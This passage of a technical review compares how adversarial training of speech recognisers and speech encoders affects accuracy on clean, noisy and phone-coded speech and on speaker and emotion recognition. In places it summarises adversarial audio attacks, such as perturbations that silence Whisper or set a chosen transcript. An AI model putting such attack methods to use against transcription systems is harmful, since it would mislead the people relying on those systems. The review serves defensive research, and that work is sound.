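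Defending against fewer attacks limits the rise in word error rate on clean speech more, but does not prevent it. Excluding large-v3-turbo, standard adversarial fine-tuning raised the rate by an average of 4.6 points across the other nine combinations, and TransferBreaker raised it by 2.9. Training only on perturbations computed on the public model, the narrowest of the defences, still raised it by 2.3 points. About half of the standard method's increase therefore occurs even when the model has to resist only one fixed source of attacks. Part of the reason may be that, at a weight of 4, clean recordings supply only a fifth of the weight in the transcription loss.

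Nafez and colleagues also tested languages with very little data. Common Voice's training set has about 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, which they expanded fourfold with ordinary data augmentation. They used only the mid-sized Whisper and didn't run standard adversarial fine-tuning.

| Language | Public model, clean | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | TransferBreaker, clean | Ordinary fine-tuning, attacked | TransferBreaker, attacked |
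|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 19.8 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| Vietnamese | 27.4 | 20.7 | 22.1 | 94.3 | 34.6 |

Adversarial training raises word error rate on clean speech by 1.8 points in Finnish and 1.4 in the other language with little data. With more than ten times as much data, the same model and method raise it by 2.4 points in Polish, 2.6 in Portuguese and 1.5 in Arabic. This agrees loosely with Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training did less damage to image classifiers when examples were scarce. However, ordinary fine-tuning also achieves less with so little data, so there is less to lose. In Finnish, TransferBreaker lost 1.8 of the 4.0 points that ordinary fine-tuning had gained, a slightly larger share than in Polish. Five languages are too few to separate the effect of data quantity from that of language.

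### Whisper-small in English and Mandarin

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on defended transcribers, tested Whisper-small after four kinds of adversarial training. One used the ordinary transcription loss, and the others changed how training chose or weighted the perturbed examples. On 999 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, the original model had a clean WER of 4.75%, and the four defended versions had between 5.70% and 5.86%.

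The increase is about one point, or 20% to 23% in relative terms, close to the 24% average for standard adversarial fine-tuning in the other three languages. The test recordings contain roughly 20,000 words, enough to make a one-point increase convincing but not to rank four defences that differ by 0.16 points.

Adversarial training probably raises word error rate by at least one point, because the baseline is the public Whisper-small with no fine-tuning, while the defended versions were trained on LibriSpeech, apparently on its 100-hour set of clear recordings.

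In return, the defended models became much harder to disrupt with ordinary perturbations. Under a PGD attack computed on the public model, WER fell from 61% to between 8% and 10%. The training gave little protection against an attack that Liao and colleagues designed. Their attack alters the vectors that a speech encoder produces and uses a second network to turn them back into sound, instead of adding noise to the recording. Under this attack, WER was 75% for the original model and 67% to 71% for the defended ones.

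The effect of adversarial training on clean Mandarin transcription is unknown. On AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin recordings, Liao and colleagues measured a character error rate of 6.29% for the baseline and between 5.22% and 5.87% for the defended models. But they fine-tuned the baseline on AISHELL-1's development set and the defended models on its training set, which is several times as large. The extra Mandarin speech could easily have lowered the character error rate by a percentage point and hidden a similar increase from adversarial training. Liao and colleagues do not report a model trained on the full training set without adversarial examples, which is needed to separate the two effects.

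Some of the other Mandarin figures also look wrong. Liao and colleagues tested defences that clean the audio before transcription. With AudioPure, the character error rate was 27.67% on clean recordings but 5.96% on recordings that began with a short sound designed to silence Whisper. Two other cleaning methods also did better on the attacked recordings than on clean ones. An attack should not improve a transcript, so some of these numbers may be misprints or come from different test conditions. The adversarial training figures don't have this contradiction, but the Mandarin results are weak evidence either way.

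### A larger loss in an older model

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) reports the largest loss of accuracy on clean speech of any study covered here. The researchers wanted to protect conversations from eavesdropping software by playing a quiet disruptive sound in the room, and they used adversarial training to make a transcriber that was harder to disrupt. They fine-tuned DeepSpeech, an older transcriber already trained on LibriSpeech, on batches that were half clean and half perturbed, with three PGD steps for each perturbation. Its clean WER rose from 11.3% to 18.7%, which is about 670 more errors per hour of speech, while its WER under a white-box PGD attack fell only from 100.9% to 82.8%.

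Chiquier and colleagues did not train a second copy of DeepSpeech for equally long on clean speech alone. That comparison matters less here than for Whisper-small, because DeepSpeech had already seen LibriSpeech and probably had little left to gain from it. They stopped the adversarial training once they judged that the WER under attack had dropped enough. The 7.4-point rise in WER on clean speech therefore applies only to that stopping point, and they had little reason to optimise the model for clean speech.

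A denoiser did better on both clean and attacked speech. When Chiquier and colleagues placed one in front of the original DeepSpeech, clean WER rose only to 12.1%, and WER under the PGD attack was 28.0%. Later tests on Whisper were less favourable. Nafez and colleagues added a denoiser to the ordinarily fine-tuned Polish model, which raised clean WER from 9.6% to 10.9%. WER under attack was still 64.2%, against 44.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. A stronger cleaning method, which rebuilds the audio with a generative model, raised clean WER to 23.1%. In the English tests by Liao and colleagues, three of four cleaning methods raised clean WER more than adversarial training did. The fourth barely changed clean WER, at 4.80%, but WER under PGD was still 46%. For Whisper, then, a rise of a few points in clean WER is not unusually high for a defence that works.

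### Two reported improvements

Some researchers use adversarial examples mainly to improve ordinary transcription. *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition* (Sun, Guo and colleagues) proposed them to help transcribers cope better with noise in real use. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) built on this idea, using more than 200 hours of recorded talks to train a transcriber that combines CTC with a text decoder.

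The adversarially trained models had WERs of 16.5% and 16.9% on clean speech, compared with 18.6% for the baseline. With a language model helping to choose the words, they had WERs of 16.6% and 16.9%, compared with 18.3%. WER under attack fell from about 90% to between 57% and 60%.

However, Kürzinger and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The baseline, which came ready-made from a public toolkit, had 50 million parameters. The adversarially trained models had 14 million, with half as many encoder layers and half as many units per layer. The researchers did not train the smaller design without adversarial examples. A smaller network can do better on a limited amount of speech because it has less capacity to memorise the training recordings, and this alone might account for the two-point difference.

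The training schedule gives another reason for doubt. Training ran normally for five passes over the data, then for five more in which a perturbed copy of a batch was added only 5% of the time, so fewer than 3% of the training examples were adversarial. It would be surprising if so few examples cut WER under attack by more than 30 points on their own. The design change probably contributed to the robustness as well as to the clean result.

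*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes a properly matched comparison by fine-tuning SpeechLM, a pretrained speech model, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech with and without its adversarial training method. On LibriSpeech's easier test set, WER was 3.34% without the method and 3.32% with it. On the harder one, it was 7.38% without and 7.28% with. Each test set contains a little over 50,000 words, so the differences amount to about 10 words and 50 words. Chance could produce differences this small, so the result is better described as no measurable cost than as a benefit.

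SpecAugment, a standard form of data augmentation that hides random patches of the spectrogram, gave almost the same result in this set-up, 3.32% and 7.34%. Ordinary augmentation could therefore match the effect of adversarial examples on clean speech. Kürzinger and colleagues left SpecAugment out of their experiments to isolate the effect of adversarial training, so any benefit they found might also have been available without computing perturbations.

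### Do weaker perturbations explain the difference?

The two experiments in which adversarial training did not raise word error rate on clean speech used a single gradient step to compute each perturbation, whereas Nafez and colleagues used ten and Chiquier and colleagues used three. If adversarial training penalizes sensitivity, weaker perturbations should penalize it less and so raise clean word error rate less. The table compares the experiments.

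| Experiment | Perturbations used in training | Clean WER of comparison model | Clean WER after adversarial training | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nafez and colleagues, standard method | Ten steps, 22 dB | 16.4 | 20.3 | Single training runs |
| Liao and colleagues, English | Four variants | 4.75 | 5.70–5.86 | Baseline not fine-tuned |
| Chiquier and colleagues | Three steps, half of each batch | 11.3 | 18.7 | Baseline not trained further |
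| Kürzinger and colleagues | One step, 5% of batches in the second half of training | 18.6 | 16.5–16.9 | Baseline 3.6 times as large |
| Qi and colleagues | One step, applied inside the network | 3.34 | 3.32 | No test under attack |

The strength of the perturbations can't explain all of these differences. Chiquier and colleagues limited their test perturbations to 0.8% of the recording's peak. Speech peaks are usually four to eight times the average level, so this limit corresponds to an SNR of roughly 24 to 30 dB. If they trained at the same limit, their perturbations were quieter than the 22 dB ones that Nafez and colleagues used. They also took fewer steps and gave clean speech a larger share of the training. Yet their model's word error rate on clean speech rose nearly twice as much in points and almost three times as much in relative terms. The difference in models is a more likely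 reason, because DeepSpeech had been trained on one collection of read English, while the newer models had been trained on far more varied speech before fine-tuning.

Weak perturbations are a better explanation for the near-zero loss of clean accuracy that Qi and colleagues found, but where they applied the perturbations matters too. SpeechLM's lower layers turn sound into vectors that represent phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Qi and colleagues froze those layers and perturbed their output. Training could therefore make the upper layers less sensitive to changes in the phoneme vectors, but it could not change how the lower layers respond to sound. If clean accuracy falls because the encoder stops using faint acoustic details, this method could not cause that loss, but it also could not make the lower layers more resistant to a perturbed recording.

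They also varied the size of the perturbation from 0.005 to 0.015, in the units of the phoneme vectors. WER stayed at 3.32% on the easier test set and ranged from 7.28% to 7.35% on the harder one. Tripling the size had almost no effect, which suggests that these perturbations were not close to causing damage.

Freezing the lower layers can't be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues also tested an earlier method that perturbs the waveform itself, and its WERs of 3.36% and 7.36% were again indistinguishable from those of training without adversarial examples. They measured WER on clean speech and on unfamiliar kinds of recordings, but not on adversarially perturbed audio. Perturbations too weak to raise WER on clean speech may also be too weak to protect much against attacks.

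A direct test would be to train one transcriber several times, changing only the size of the perturbation, and measure WER on both clean and attacked speech each time. Tsipras and colleagues ran this kind of test on image classifiers and found that clean accuracy fell steadily as the permitted perturbation grew. In the nearest equivalent for transcription, Nafez and colleagues varied how much the perturbed recordings counted in the loss, but not how loud the perturbations were. Clean WER rose with every increase in the weight, in both models. Milder training would therefore probably raise clean WER less, but the one setting that made the increase noticeably smaller, a weight of 2, also gave slightly less protection.

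## Word error rate on noisy and compressed speech

In most of the tests so far, adversarially trained transcribers make no more errors on noisy speech than ordinary ones, even though they make more on clean speech. Noise and compression raise their WER less, sometimes by enough to outweigh the errors that adversarial training adds on clean speech.

### Babble and phone coding in Polish

Nafez and colleagues added babble, the sound of many people talking at once, to their Polish test recordings at an SNR of 15 dB, which gives the babble about 18% of the speech's amplitude. Separately, they compressed the clean recordings at 6.7 kilobits per second with AMR-NB, a standard for mobile phone calls. AMR-NB removes frequencies above about 4,000 hertz, which carry much of the energy of consonants such as "s". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with TransferBreaker on three of their four models, but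 did not include standard adversarial fine-tuning in this test.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Clean | Babble | AMR-NB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized Whisper | Ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Mid-sized Whisper | TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TransferBreaker | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS | Ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| MMS | TransferBreaker | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

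The robust wav2vec 2.0 makes 4.6 more errors per hundred words than the ordinary one on clean speech, but 1.9 fewer in babble and 4.0 fewer after phone coding. MMS follows the same pattern. The robust Whisper is also worse on clean speech and better after coding, but in babble it is still slightly worse than the ordinary version, with a word error rate of 13.2% against 12.9%. That difference could be chance, since the test set has only about four hours of speech.

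Nafez and colleagues emphasise how far WER rises from its clean value. By that measure the robust Whisper also does better in babble, with a rise of 1.2 points against 3.3. But its WER on clean speech is higher, and the total number of errors in babble, which is what matters to someone reading the transcript, did not fall.

In all six comparisons, TransferBreaker cut the rise in WER caused by noise or compression by roughly half (between 42% and 64%). The robust model therefore has a lower WER than the ordinary model when about half of the ordinary model's rise exceeds the WER that adversarial training adds on clean speech. Babble raises the ordinary Whisper's WER by only 3.3 points, so halving that rise doesn't make up for the 2.4 points added on clean speech. Coding raises the ordinary wav2vec 2.0's WER by 16.9 points, so halving that rise gives a much larger reduction.

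A penalty on sensitivity could produce this pattern, because a model that relies less on faint details is less affected when babble masks them or a phone codec removes them. A simpler explanation is that training on any kind of disturbed audio helps. The experiment can't separate the two, because Nafez and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on recordings with ordinary noise or phone coding.

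### How much of the audio has to be degraded?

As with attacks, whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common the disturbance is. Let $c$ be the number of points the robust model loses on clean speech and $g$ the number it gains on degraded speech. If a share $p$ of the audio is degraded, the two models make equally many errors when $(1-p)\,c = p\,g$, or

$$p=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For wav2vec 2.0 in babble, $c$ is 4.6 and $g$ is 1.9, so the break-even share is 4.6/6.5, or 71%.

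| Model | Babble | AMR-NB |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized Whisper | No break-even | 52% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 71% | 53% |
| MMS | 55% | 38% |

These shares are rough because small errors in the gains change them a lot. If MMS gained 1.0 point in babble instead of 1.5, its break-even share would be 64%. The shares also apply only to these disturbances. As babble gets quieter, the gain would presumably shrink and then become a loss, since the robust models do worse when there is no babble.

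A service that transcribes podcasts would fall well below these shares, and one that transcribes only mobile phone calls would fall above them. On the phone-coded recordings, the robust models made between 2.2 and 4.0 fewer errors per hundred words. But the phone-call service could also compress its own training recordings with the same codec, which takes almost no computing time, and might gain more that way. Without a comparison of the two methods, the result shows that adversarial training has a useful side effect on phone speech, but not that it is a good way to prepare a model for it.

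### Aurora-4 and CHiME-4

An older experiment does include a baseline trained on noise. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) used Aurora-4, a set of newspaper sentences read aloud. The ordinary and adversarially trained transcribers both learned from 7,138 recordings made with two microphones, some clean and some with one of six noises at 10 to 20 dB. The adversarial version also learned from a perturbed copy of each batch. To make each copy, the researchers used a single gradient step to move every value in the spectrogram up or down by the same amount, which they had tuned on separate recordings.

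They repeated the comparison with a teacher, a second network trained on the clean versions of the recordings. The transcriber received the noisy versions and learned to imitate the teacher's outputs. They also tried random perturbations of the same size here. The table gives the word error rates.

| Test recordings | Ordinary | Adversarial | Teacher only | Teacher, adversarial | Teacher, random |
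|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21 | 3.51 | 2.86 | 3.08 | 3.62 |
| Noisy | 6.08 | 5.84 | 5.49 | 5.42 | 5.69 |
| Clean, distorted by microphone | 6.41 | 5.79 | 5.25 | 4.89 | 5.60 |
| Noisy and distorted | 18.11 | 14.75 | 15.80 | 13.09 | 14.89 |

The pattern matches the Polish one. Adversarial examples raised WER on clean speech by 0.3 points and lowered it everywhere else, most of all where it was highest. The break-even share is 8% for recordings that are both noisy and distorted, and 56% for recordings that are only noisy, which is close to the figure for MMS in babble. The clean test has 330 sentences, or roughly 5,000 words, so the increase on clean speech is about 15 errors and could be chance. The 3.4-point reduction on the hardest recordings was measured on six times as many sentences and is much more reliable.

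On the noisy and distorted recordings, random perturbations lowered WER by 0.9 points compared with the teacher alone, while adversarial perturbations of the same size lowered it by 2.7. More training examples or more noise therefore can't account for the whole benefit of adversarial training. On clean speech, the random perturbations did more harm than the adversarial ones. The explanation that adversarial training penalizes sensitivity does not predict this, but the difference is again only a few dozen words.

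Sun and colleagues also tested on CHiME-4, which has recordings made on a tablet in buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. Training on adversarial examples lowered WER from 30.6% to 28.8% on the real recordings and from 26.6% to 25.2% on the simulated ones, and WER fell in every location. It fell most on the real bus recordings, which were the hardest of the real ones, from 44.0% to 41.0%. Without a clean test, a break-even share can't be calculated.

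These transcription models were small by current standards, with two convolutional layers and four ordinary ones, and had no pretraining. Sun and colleagues wanted to improve transcription of speech with natural noise and did not report how the models performed under attack.

Later experiments with weak perturbations found smaller benefits in noise, or none. Kürzinger and colleagues added white noise at 5 dB to their recorded talks. WER rose by 50 points for the baseline and by 48 and 49 points for the two adversarially trained models, so adversarial training hardly changed their tolerance of noise. The adversarially trained models, which were also smaller than the baseline, still made fewer errors in total, as they had on clean speech.

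Qi and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained SpeechLM models on audiobooks and tested them on eight collections unlike the training data, including CHiME-4. Adversarial perturbations of the waveform gave an average WER of 35.0%, the same as SpecAugment's. (The averages printed in the paper are higher, at about 36.2% for both, and don't match the individual results.) On CHiME-4, ordinary augmentation with noise, echoes and changes of pitch worked far better than perturbing the waveform, with a WER of 35.7% compared with 46.1%. Their own method, which uses augmented recordings to guide adversarial perturbations of the phoneme vectors, reached 32.7%.

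### Does training on noise protect against attacks?

If adversarial training gives some resistance to noise, training on noise might give some resistance to attacks, with much smaller drawbacks. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested this on a wav2vec 2.0 model, a Transformer, and two recurrent models with text decoders that differ mainly in vocabulary and language model. They trained each model on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: without augmentation, with small speed changes, and with speed changes, background noise and echoes.

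They then ran a white-box attack on every model. The attack searches for a perturbation that makes the transcriber output a sentence the attacker chose, and once it succeeds, it keeps making the perturbation quieter. A defence can therefore help by making the attack fail or by forcing the attacker to add more audible noise. The table compares no augmentation with the full set of augmentations, over 300 recordings. The SNR is an average over short segments of each recording.

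| Transcriber | Attack success, none | Attack success, full | SNR, none | SNR, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 18.5 dB | 18.3 dB |
| Recurrent, 5,000-unit vocabulary | 88% | 74% | 9.3 dB | 6.7 dB |
| Recurrent, 1,000-unit vocabulary | 98% | 96% | 19.4 dB | 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 28.9 dB | 27.6 dB |

Pizzi and colleagues found that noise augmentation made the two recurrent models harder to attack, with the attacker needing perturbations about 3 dB louder. They conclude that augmentation improves adversarial robustness and should be standard practice, but the improvement is too small to serve as a defence. Even in the best case, the attacker could choose the transcript for three-quarters of the recordings, and the attack on the Transformer succeeded after about 20 steps with or without augmentation.

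Noise augmentation worked much better than adversarial training on noisy speech. In the recurrent models it lowered WER on noisy speech by 8.0 and 6.7 points and raised it on clean speech by 0.4 and 0.8. The gains would therefore offset the losses if 5% to 10% of recordings were noisy, whereas with TransferBreaker more than half would have to contain babble. In the other two models, noise augmentation lowered WER on both clean and noisy speech. The comparison somewhat favors noise augmentation, because Pizzi and colleagues tested on the same kinds of noise they had used in training. Still, a developer who only wants better transcripts of noisy speech has little reason to choose adversarial training.

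Among existing models, one that handles natural noise better than another can still be more vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) tested public transcription models under 114 kinds of disturbance, including background noise, echoes, sound effects and attacks. For natural disturbances, the researchers adjusted the rise in WER for how badly each one degrades the sound. On this measure, where lower is better, a large Whisper model averaged 13.0 in English and a large wav2vec 2.0 model averaged 42.4. But when the researchers attacked each recording individually, WER rose by 53.6 points for Whisper and 31.1 for wav2vec 2.0.

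Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, computed perturbations that disrupt several speech encoders at once. HuBERT's WER was 193% with these perturbations and 9.8% with random noise of the same energy. When the researchers shifted the perturbation in time, so that it no longer lined up with the speech, WER was 13.9%. The damage therefore came almost entirely from the match between the perturbation and the sounds it covered, which rarely occurs in training on random noise.

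Zhang and colleagues use both kinds of training. They first train their encoder on about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise, then fine-tune it on 2,000 attacked recordings at a twentieth of the learning rate to preserve what it has already learned.

### Rooms, accents and competing voices

The Polish test covers only mild conditions. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, simulated how 15 people's voices would sound in 14 furnished rooms. The 15 leading transcription systems had an average WER of 4.4% on the original close recordings. In the simulated rooms, their average WER was 10.1% when the SNR was at least 14 dB, 20.5% between 8 and 12 dB, and 41.3% at 6 dB or below. WER rose another one to three points when the talker moved around. The babble in the Polish test, at 15 dB, would fall in the easiest of these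 bands, and the test had no room echo.

If adversarial training halved the rise in WER in the worst of these rooms, as it roughly did in Polish, it would remove about 18 errors per hundred words, several times as many as it adds on clean speech. We can't count on this, because loud noise covers whole sounds as well as faint details, and echoes smear each sound over the ones that follow. Clean WER is also a poor guide to which robust encoder would do well there, since the transcribers in the benchmark ranged from 28% to 57% in the noisiest rooms, although all of them were between 3.8% and 5.4% on close speech.

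A single competing speaker is intelligible, unlike the murmur of many voices in babble, so a model has to transcribe one voice and ignore the other. Being less sensitive to small changes in sound doesn't determine which voice to transcribe. With accented speech, a less sensitive model might ignore harmless differences in pronunciation, or it might confuse words that the accent makes more alike.

The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, whose eight datasets include AMI, a set of recorded meetings. Word error rate on AMI was between 44.5% and 46.1% for every method they tried, adversarial or not. They did not test the models under attack, so it is unclear whether any of them were robust.

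Two existing benchmarks could properly test adversarially trained encoders, but neither lists one among the systems tested. *Speech Robust Bench*, by Shah and colleagues, includes accented speech, room acoustics and recordings from distant microphones at meetings and dinner parties, and its code is public. *FFASR*, by Saini and colleagues, accepts any openly released model. The TransferBreaker models could not be entered as they are, because Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned them for other languages, while *FFASR* is in English and *Speech Robust Bench* is in English and Spanish.

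## Speaker identity, emotion and intent

Word error rate measures only transcription errors, but an audio-language model may also have to identify a speaker, their emotion or the intent of a command. Adversarial training could damage these abilities without changing the transcripts. Mousavi and colleagues tested three pretrained encoders and found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by one to two points in recognizing keywords and spoken commands, and by two to just over three points in recognizing emotions and speakers.

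### Where an encoder holds the voice

A good transcriber produces the same text for a sentence regardless of the speaker or their mood, so training for transcription rewards an encoder for ignoring differences between voices. Pretraining without transcripts seems to have a similar but milder effect. According to *Extracting speaker and emotion information from self-supervised speech models via channel-wise correlations* (2022), an encoder has to model the speaker and the emotion in its middle layers to suppress them at its output.

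Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, trained a small classifier to identify the speaker from each layer's average over a recording. Across four encoders, including Whisper, tested on 20 Mandarin speakers, the best layer was always among the first five and gave 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy, while the final layer gave 92.0% to 95.3%. With 98 speakers, accuracy in WavLM fell from about 97% in the lowest layers to about 76% in the highest. But Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, compared 11 encoders and found that larger ones recover speaker information in their deep layers.

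Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, tested how well speakers could be identified from single time steps in wav2vec 2.0, before and after it was trained for transcription. Identification became easier towards the later layers of the original model but harder towards those of the transcription model, though it stayed above chance.

Training an encoder to transcribe words doesn't have to remove information about the voice, though. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. A linear classifier identified the style correctly 51% of the time from the lowest layer of a large Whisper encoder and 83% of the time from the highest, compared with 14% for guessing. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports 97% accuracy in identifying accents from a middle-to-late layer of a newer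 Whisper model.

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes in sound. If the cues that separate two voices are fainter than those that separate two words, the encoder should lose information about the speaker before it loses information about the words. This risk is probably greatest when the training loss mostly rewards correct text, as it does for Nafez and colleagues, who tested their models only on transcription.

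### Testing a frozen encoder

Mousavi's group uses a standard test that Yang, Chi and colleagues introduced in *SUPERB* (2021). A developer freezes the encoder, runs a recording through it and averages each layer's vectors over time, which leaves one vector per layer. A mixture of these vectors then goes to a linear classifier:

$$z(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\alpha_\ell\,q_\ell(x),\qquad \text{answer}=\arg\max_k\big(w_k\cdot z(x)+b_k\big)$$

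Here $q_\ell(x)$ is the averaged vector from layer $\ell$, rescaled so that layers are comparable. The mixing weights $\alpha_\ell$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Each possible answer $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and offset $b_k$. Training on clean, labelled recordings changes only $\alpha_\ell$, $w_k$ and $b_k$. wav2vec 2.0 Large has 24 layers, so a speaker classifier can draw mainly on the lower ones and a keyword classifier on the upper ones.

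If accuracy falls on this test after adversarial training, the encoder's output may still contain the speaker's identity, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The test can also understate the damage, because the learned mixture of layers can avoid those that adversarial training damaged most. Older tests used only the last layer, according to *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024). Audio-language models usually still do, so they might lose more than this test shows.

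Mousavi and colleagues chose four tasks. The keyword task is to label a recording as one of ten short words, silence or anything else. The intent task is to identify the action, object and location in a command such as "turn on the lights in the kitchen". The speaker task uses VoxCeleb1, which contains interviews with more than a thousand celebrities. The emotion task is to label recordings of actors performing dialogues, taken from IEMOCAP, as neutral, happy, sad or angry.

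The attacker has full access to the encoder, the mixture and the classifier, and can add a perturbation at an SNR of 30 dB. Each of the four attacks uses 50 steps and two starts.

### How much clean accuracy each task loses

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent for wav2vec 2.0 Large.

| Version | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2 / 5.5 | 94.1 / 2.7 | 87.6 / 0.5 | 67.5 / 0.8 |
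| FARE-style | 91.7 / 39.7 | 90.5 / 36.8 | 83.9 / 16.0 | 64.9 / 9.7 |
| Last layer stabilised | 92.5 / 38.2 | 91.2 / 36.1 | 84.1 / 15.6 | 64.8 / 9.8 |
| All layers stabilised | 93.7 / 62.2 | 92.8 / 61.0 | 84.4 / 34.8 | 65.2 / 26.5 |
| All layers, wider margins | 92.3 / 67.4 | 91.6 / 66.7 | 83.6 / 37.7 | 64.0 / 29.6 |
| All layers, classifier trained on attacks | 90.4 / 71.8 | 89.4 / 69.0 | 81.5 / 39.8 | 62.1 / 31.8 |
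| Full adversarial training | 91.0 / 82.9 | 90.8 / 77.5 | 82.1 / 53.0 | 62.6 / 38.7 |

Stabilising all the layers lowered speaker accuracy by 3.2 points, from 87.6% to 84.4%, and emotion accuracy by 2.3 points, from 67.5% to 65.2%. Keyword accuracy fell by 1.5 points and intent accuracy by 1.3. Full adversarial training changes the encoder and classifier together, using labelled recordings from the task, and produces a separate encoder for every task. It lowered speaker accuracy by 5.5 points, emotion by 4.9, keywords by 4.2 and intent by 3.3.

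Those larger losses are probably still underestimates, because the baseline is a frozen encoder with a new classifier, whereas full adversarial training also adapts the encoder to the task. Ordinary training of the whole system on the same recordings would probably have beaten that baseline, as ordinary fine-tuning beat the public model in transcription.

The other two encoders lost almost exactly as much clean accuracy when the training stabilised all their layers. The next table gives the losses in points.

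| Encoder | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| HuBERT Large | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| WavLM Large | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Intent recognition lost the least accuracy in all three, followed by keywords, emotion and speaker. Accuracy typically varied by half a point to a point between three runs of classifier training, so the gap between any two cells could be chance, but the repeated order probably isn't. But the runs share a single hardened copy of each encoder, and a second round of adversarial training might give somewhat different losses. All the results also come from one research group.

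Whether adversarial training harms recognition of the voice more than recognition of the words depends on how the loss is measured. Averaged over the three encoders, errors rose by about a third for keywords, intent and speakers. Speaker identification loses more points largely because it is harder to begin with. Errors on emotion rose by only 7%, but even the original encoders get nearly a third of the answers wrong. For emotion, it may be better to measure how much accuracy the encoder adds over a plain spectrogram. In *SUPERB*, the same kind of classifier scored 35.4% on emotion using only a spectrogram. Wav2vec 2.0 adds about 32 points, and adversarial training removes 7% of that gain. For keywords and intent, it removes less than 2% of the gain.

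The emotion result may also hide some loss of tone, because angry sentences often contain angry words that a classifier can use. *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026) found that starting from a model trained on transcription improved recognition of both emotions and speakers. It suggests that such tests may rely partly on the words, though better acoustic vectors could also explain the improvement. If adversarial training keeps the words but loses some of the tone, accuracy on IEMOCAP will fall by less than the model's ability to detect tone. Tests on recordings of one sentence in several styles, like those that Koduru and colleagues used, would separate the effect of tone from the effect of words.

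These results can't be compared directly with the transcription results, because Mousavi and colleagues tested only classification, and nobody has reported transcripts from these hardened encoders. Choosing among ten keywords is far easier than transcribing a sentence, so a loss of 1.5 points on keywords could come with a much larger rise in word error rate.

### What the preservation term protects

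Without the preservation term, wav2vec 2.0's average clean accuracy over the four tasks fell by 20.8 points, from 86% to 65%. Only about a quarter of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with more than half with the term. The average doesn't show whether accuracy fell more in recognizing voices or words.

The preservation term may still protect the voice less than the words. Shen and colleagues reconstructed wav2vec 2.0's vectors from descriptions of the recording and measured how much the squared error grew when they left one description out. The error grew less when they left out the speaker's identity than when they left out the speech sounds or acoustic measurements such as pitch, both before and after training for transcription. The preservation term also measures squared error, so it may do little to protect what distinguishes speakers. This would help explain why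 speaker identification loses the most points. However, pitch is itself part of a voice, so the comparison understates how much the vectors depend on the speaker.

Across the three encoders, stabilising only the last layer lowered clean accuracy by about three points, both on keywords and intent and on speakers and emotions. Stabilising every layer cut the loss to about 1.4 points on keywords and intent, but only to 2.7 on speakers and emotions. One possible reason is that stabilising the last layer alone forces large changes in the upper layers, which carry information about the words. Stabilising every layer changes those layers less but changes the lower ones more, where speaker information is often strongest. Mousavi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

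Training that reduced the average movement over all layers gave robust accuracy 4.5 points lower than training that reduced the largest movement, with almost the same clean loss.

### Answers that survive an attack

Robust accuracy for speakers and emotions remains low in every version. To raise it, the researchers added a step that changes only the classifier. For a recording whose correct answer is $y$, the distance to the boundary with another answer $j$ is

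$$m_{yj}(x)=\frac{(w_y-w_j)\cdot z(x)+b_y-b_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|}$$

An attack has to move the mixture at least this far to change $y$ into $j$. Ordinary training can reduce its loss by making all the weights larger, which doesn't move the boundaries. Dividing by the length of $w_y-w_j$ removes this shortcut, so the extra step has to move the boundaries away from the clean recordings. This step needs no adversarial examples, and over the three encoders and four tasks it raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1. Training the encoder and adding this step together raised robust accuracy by an average of 50.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.2.

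After both steps, about three-quarters of the correct answers on keywords and intent stayed correct under attack, but only about half of those on speakers and emotions did. Even with full adversarial training, an attacker could overturn more than a third of wav2vec 2.0's correct answers on speakers and emotions.

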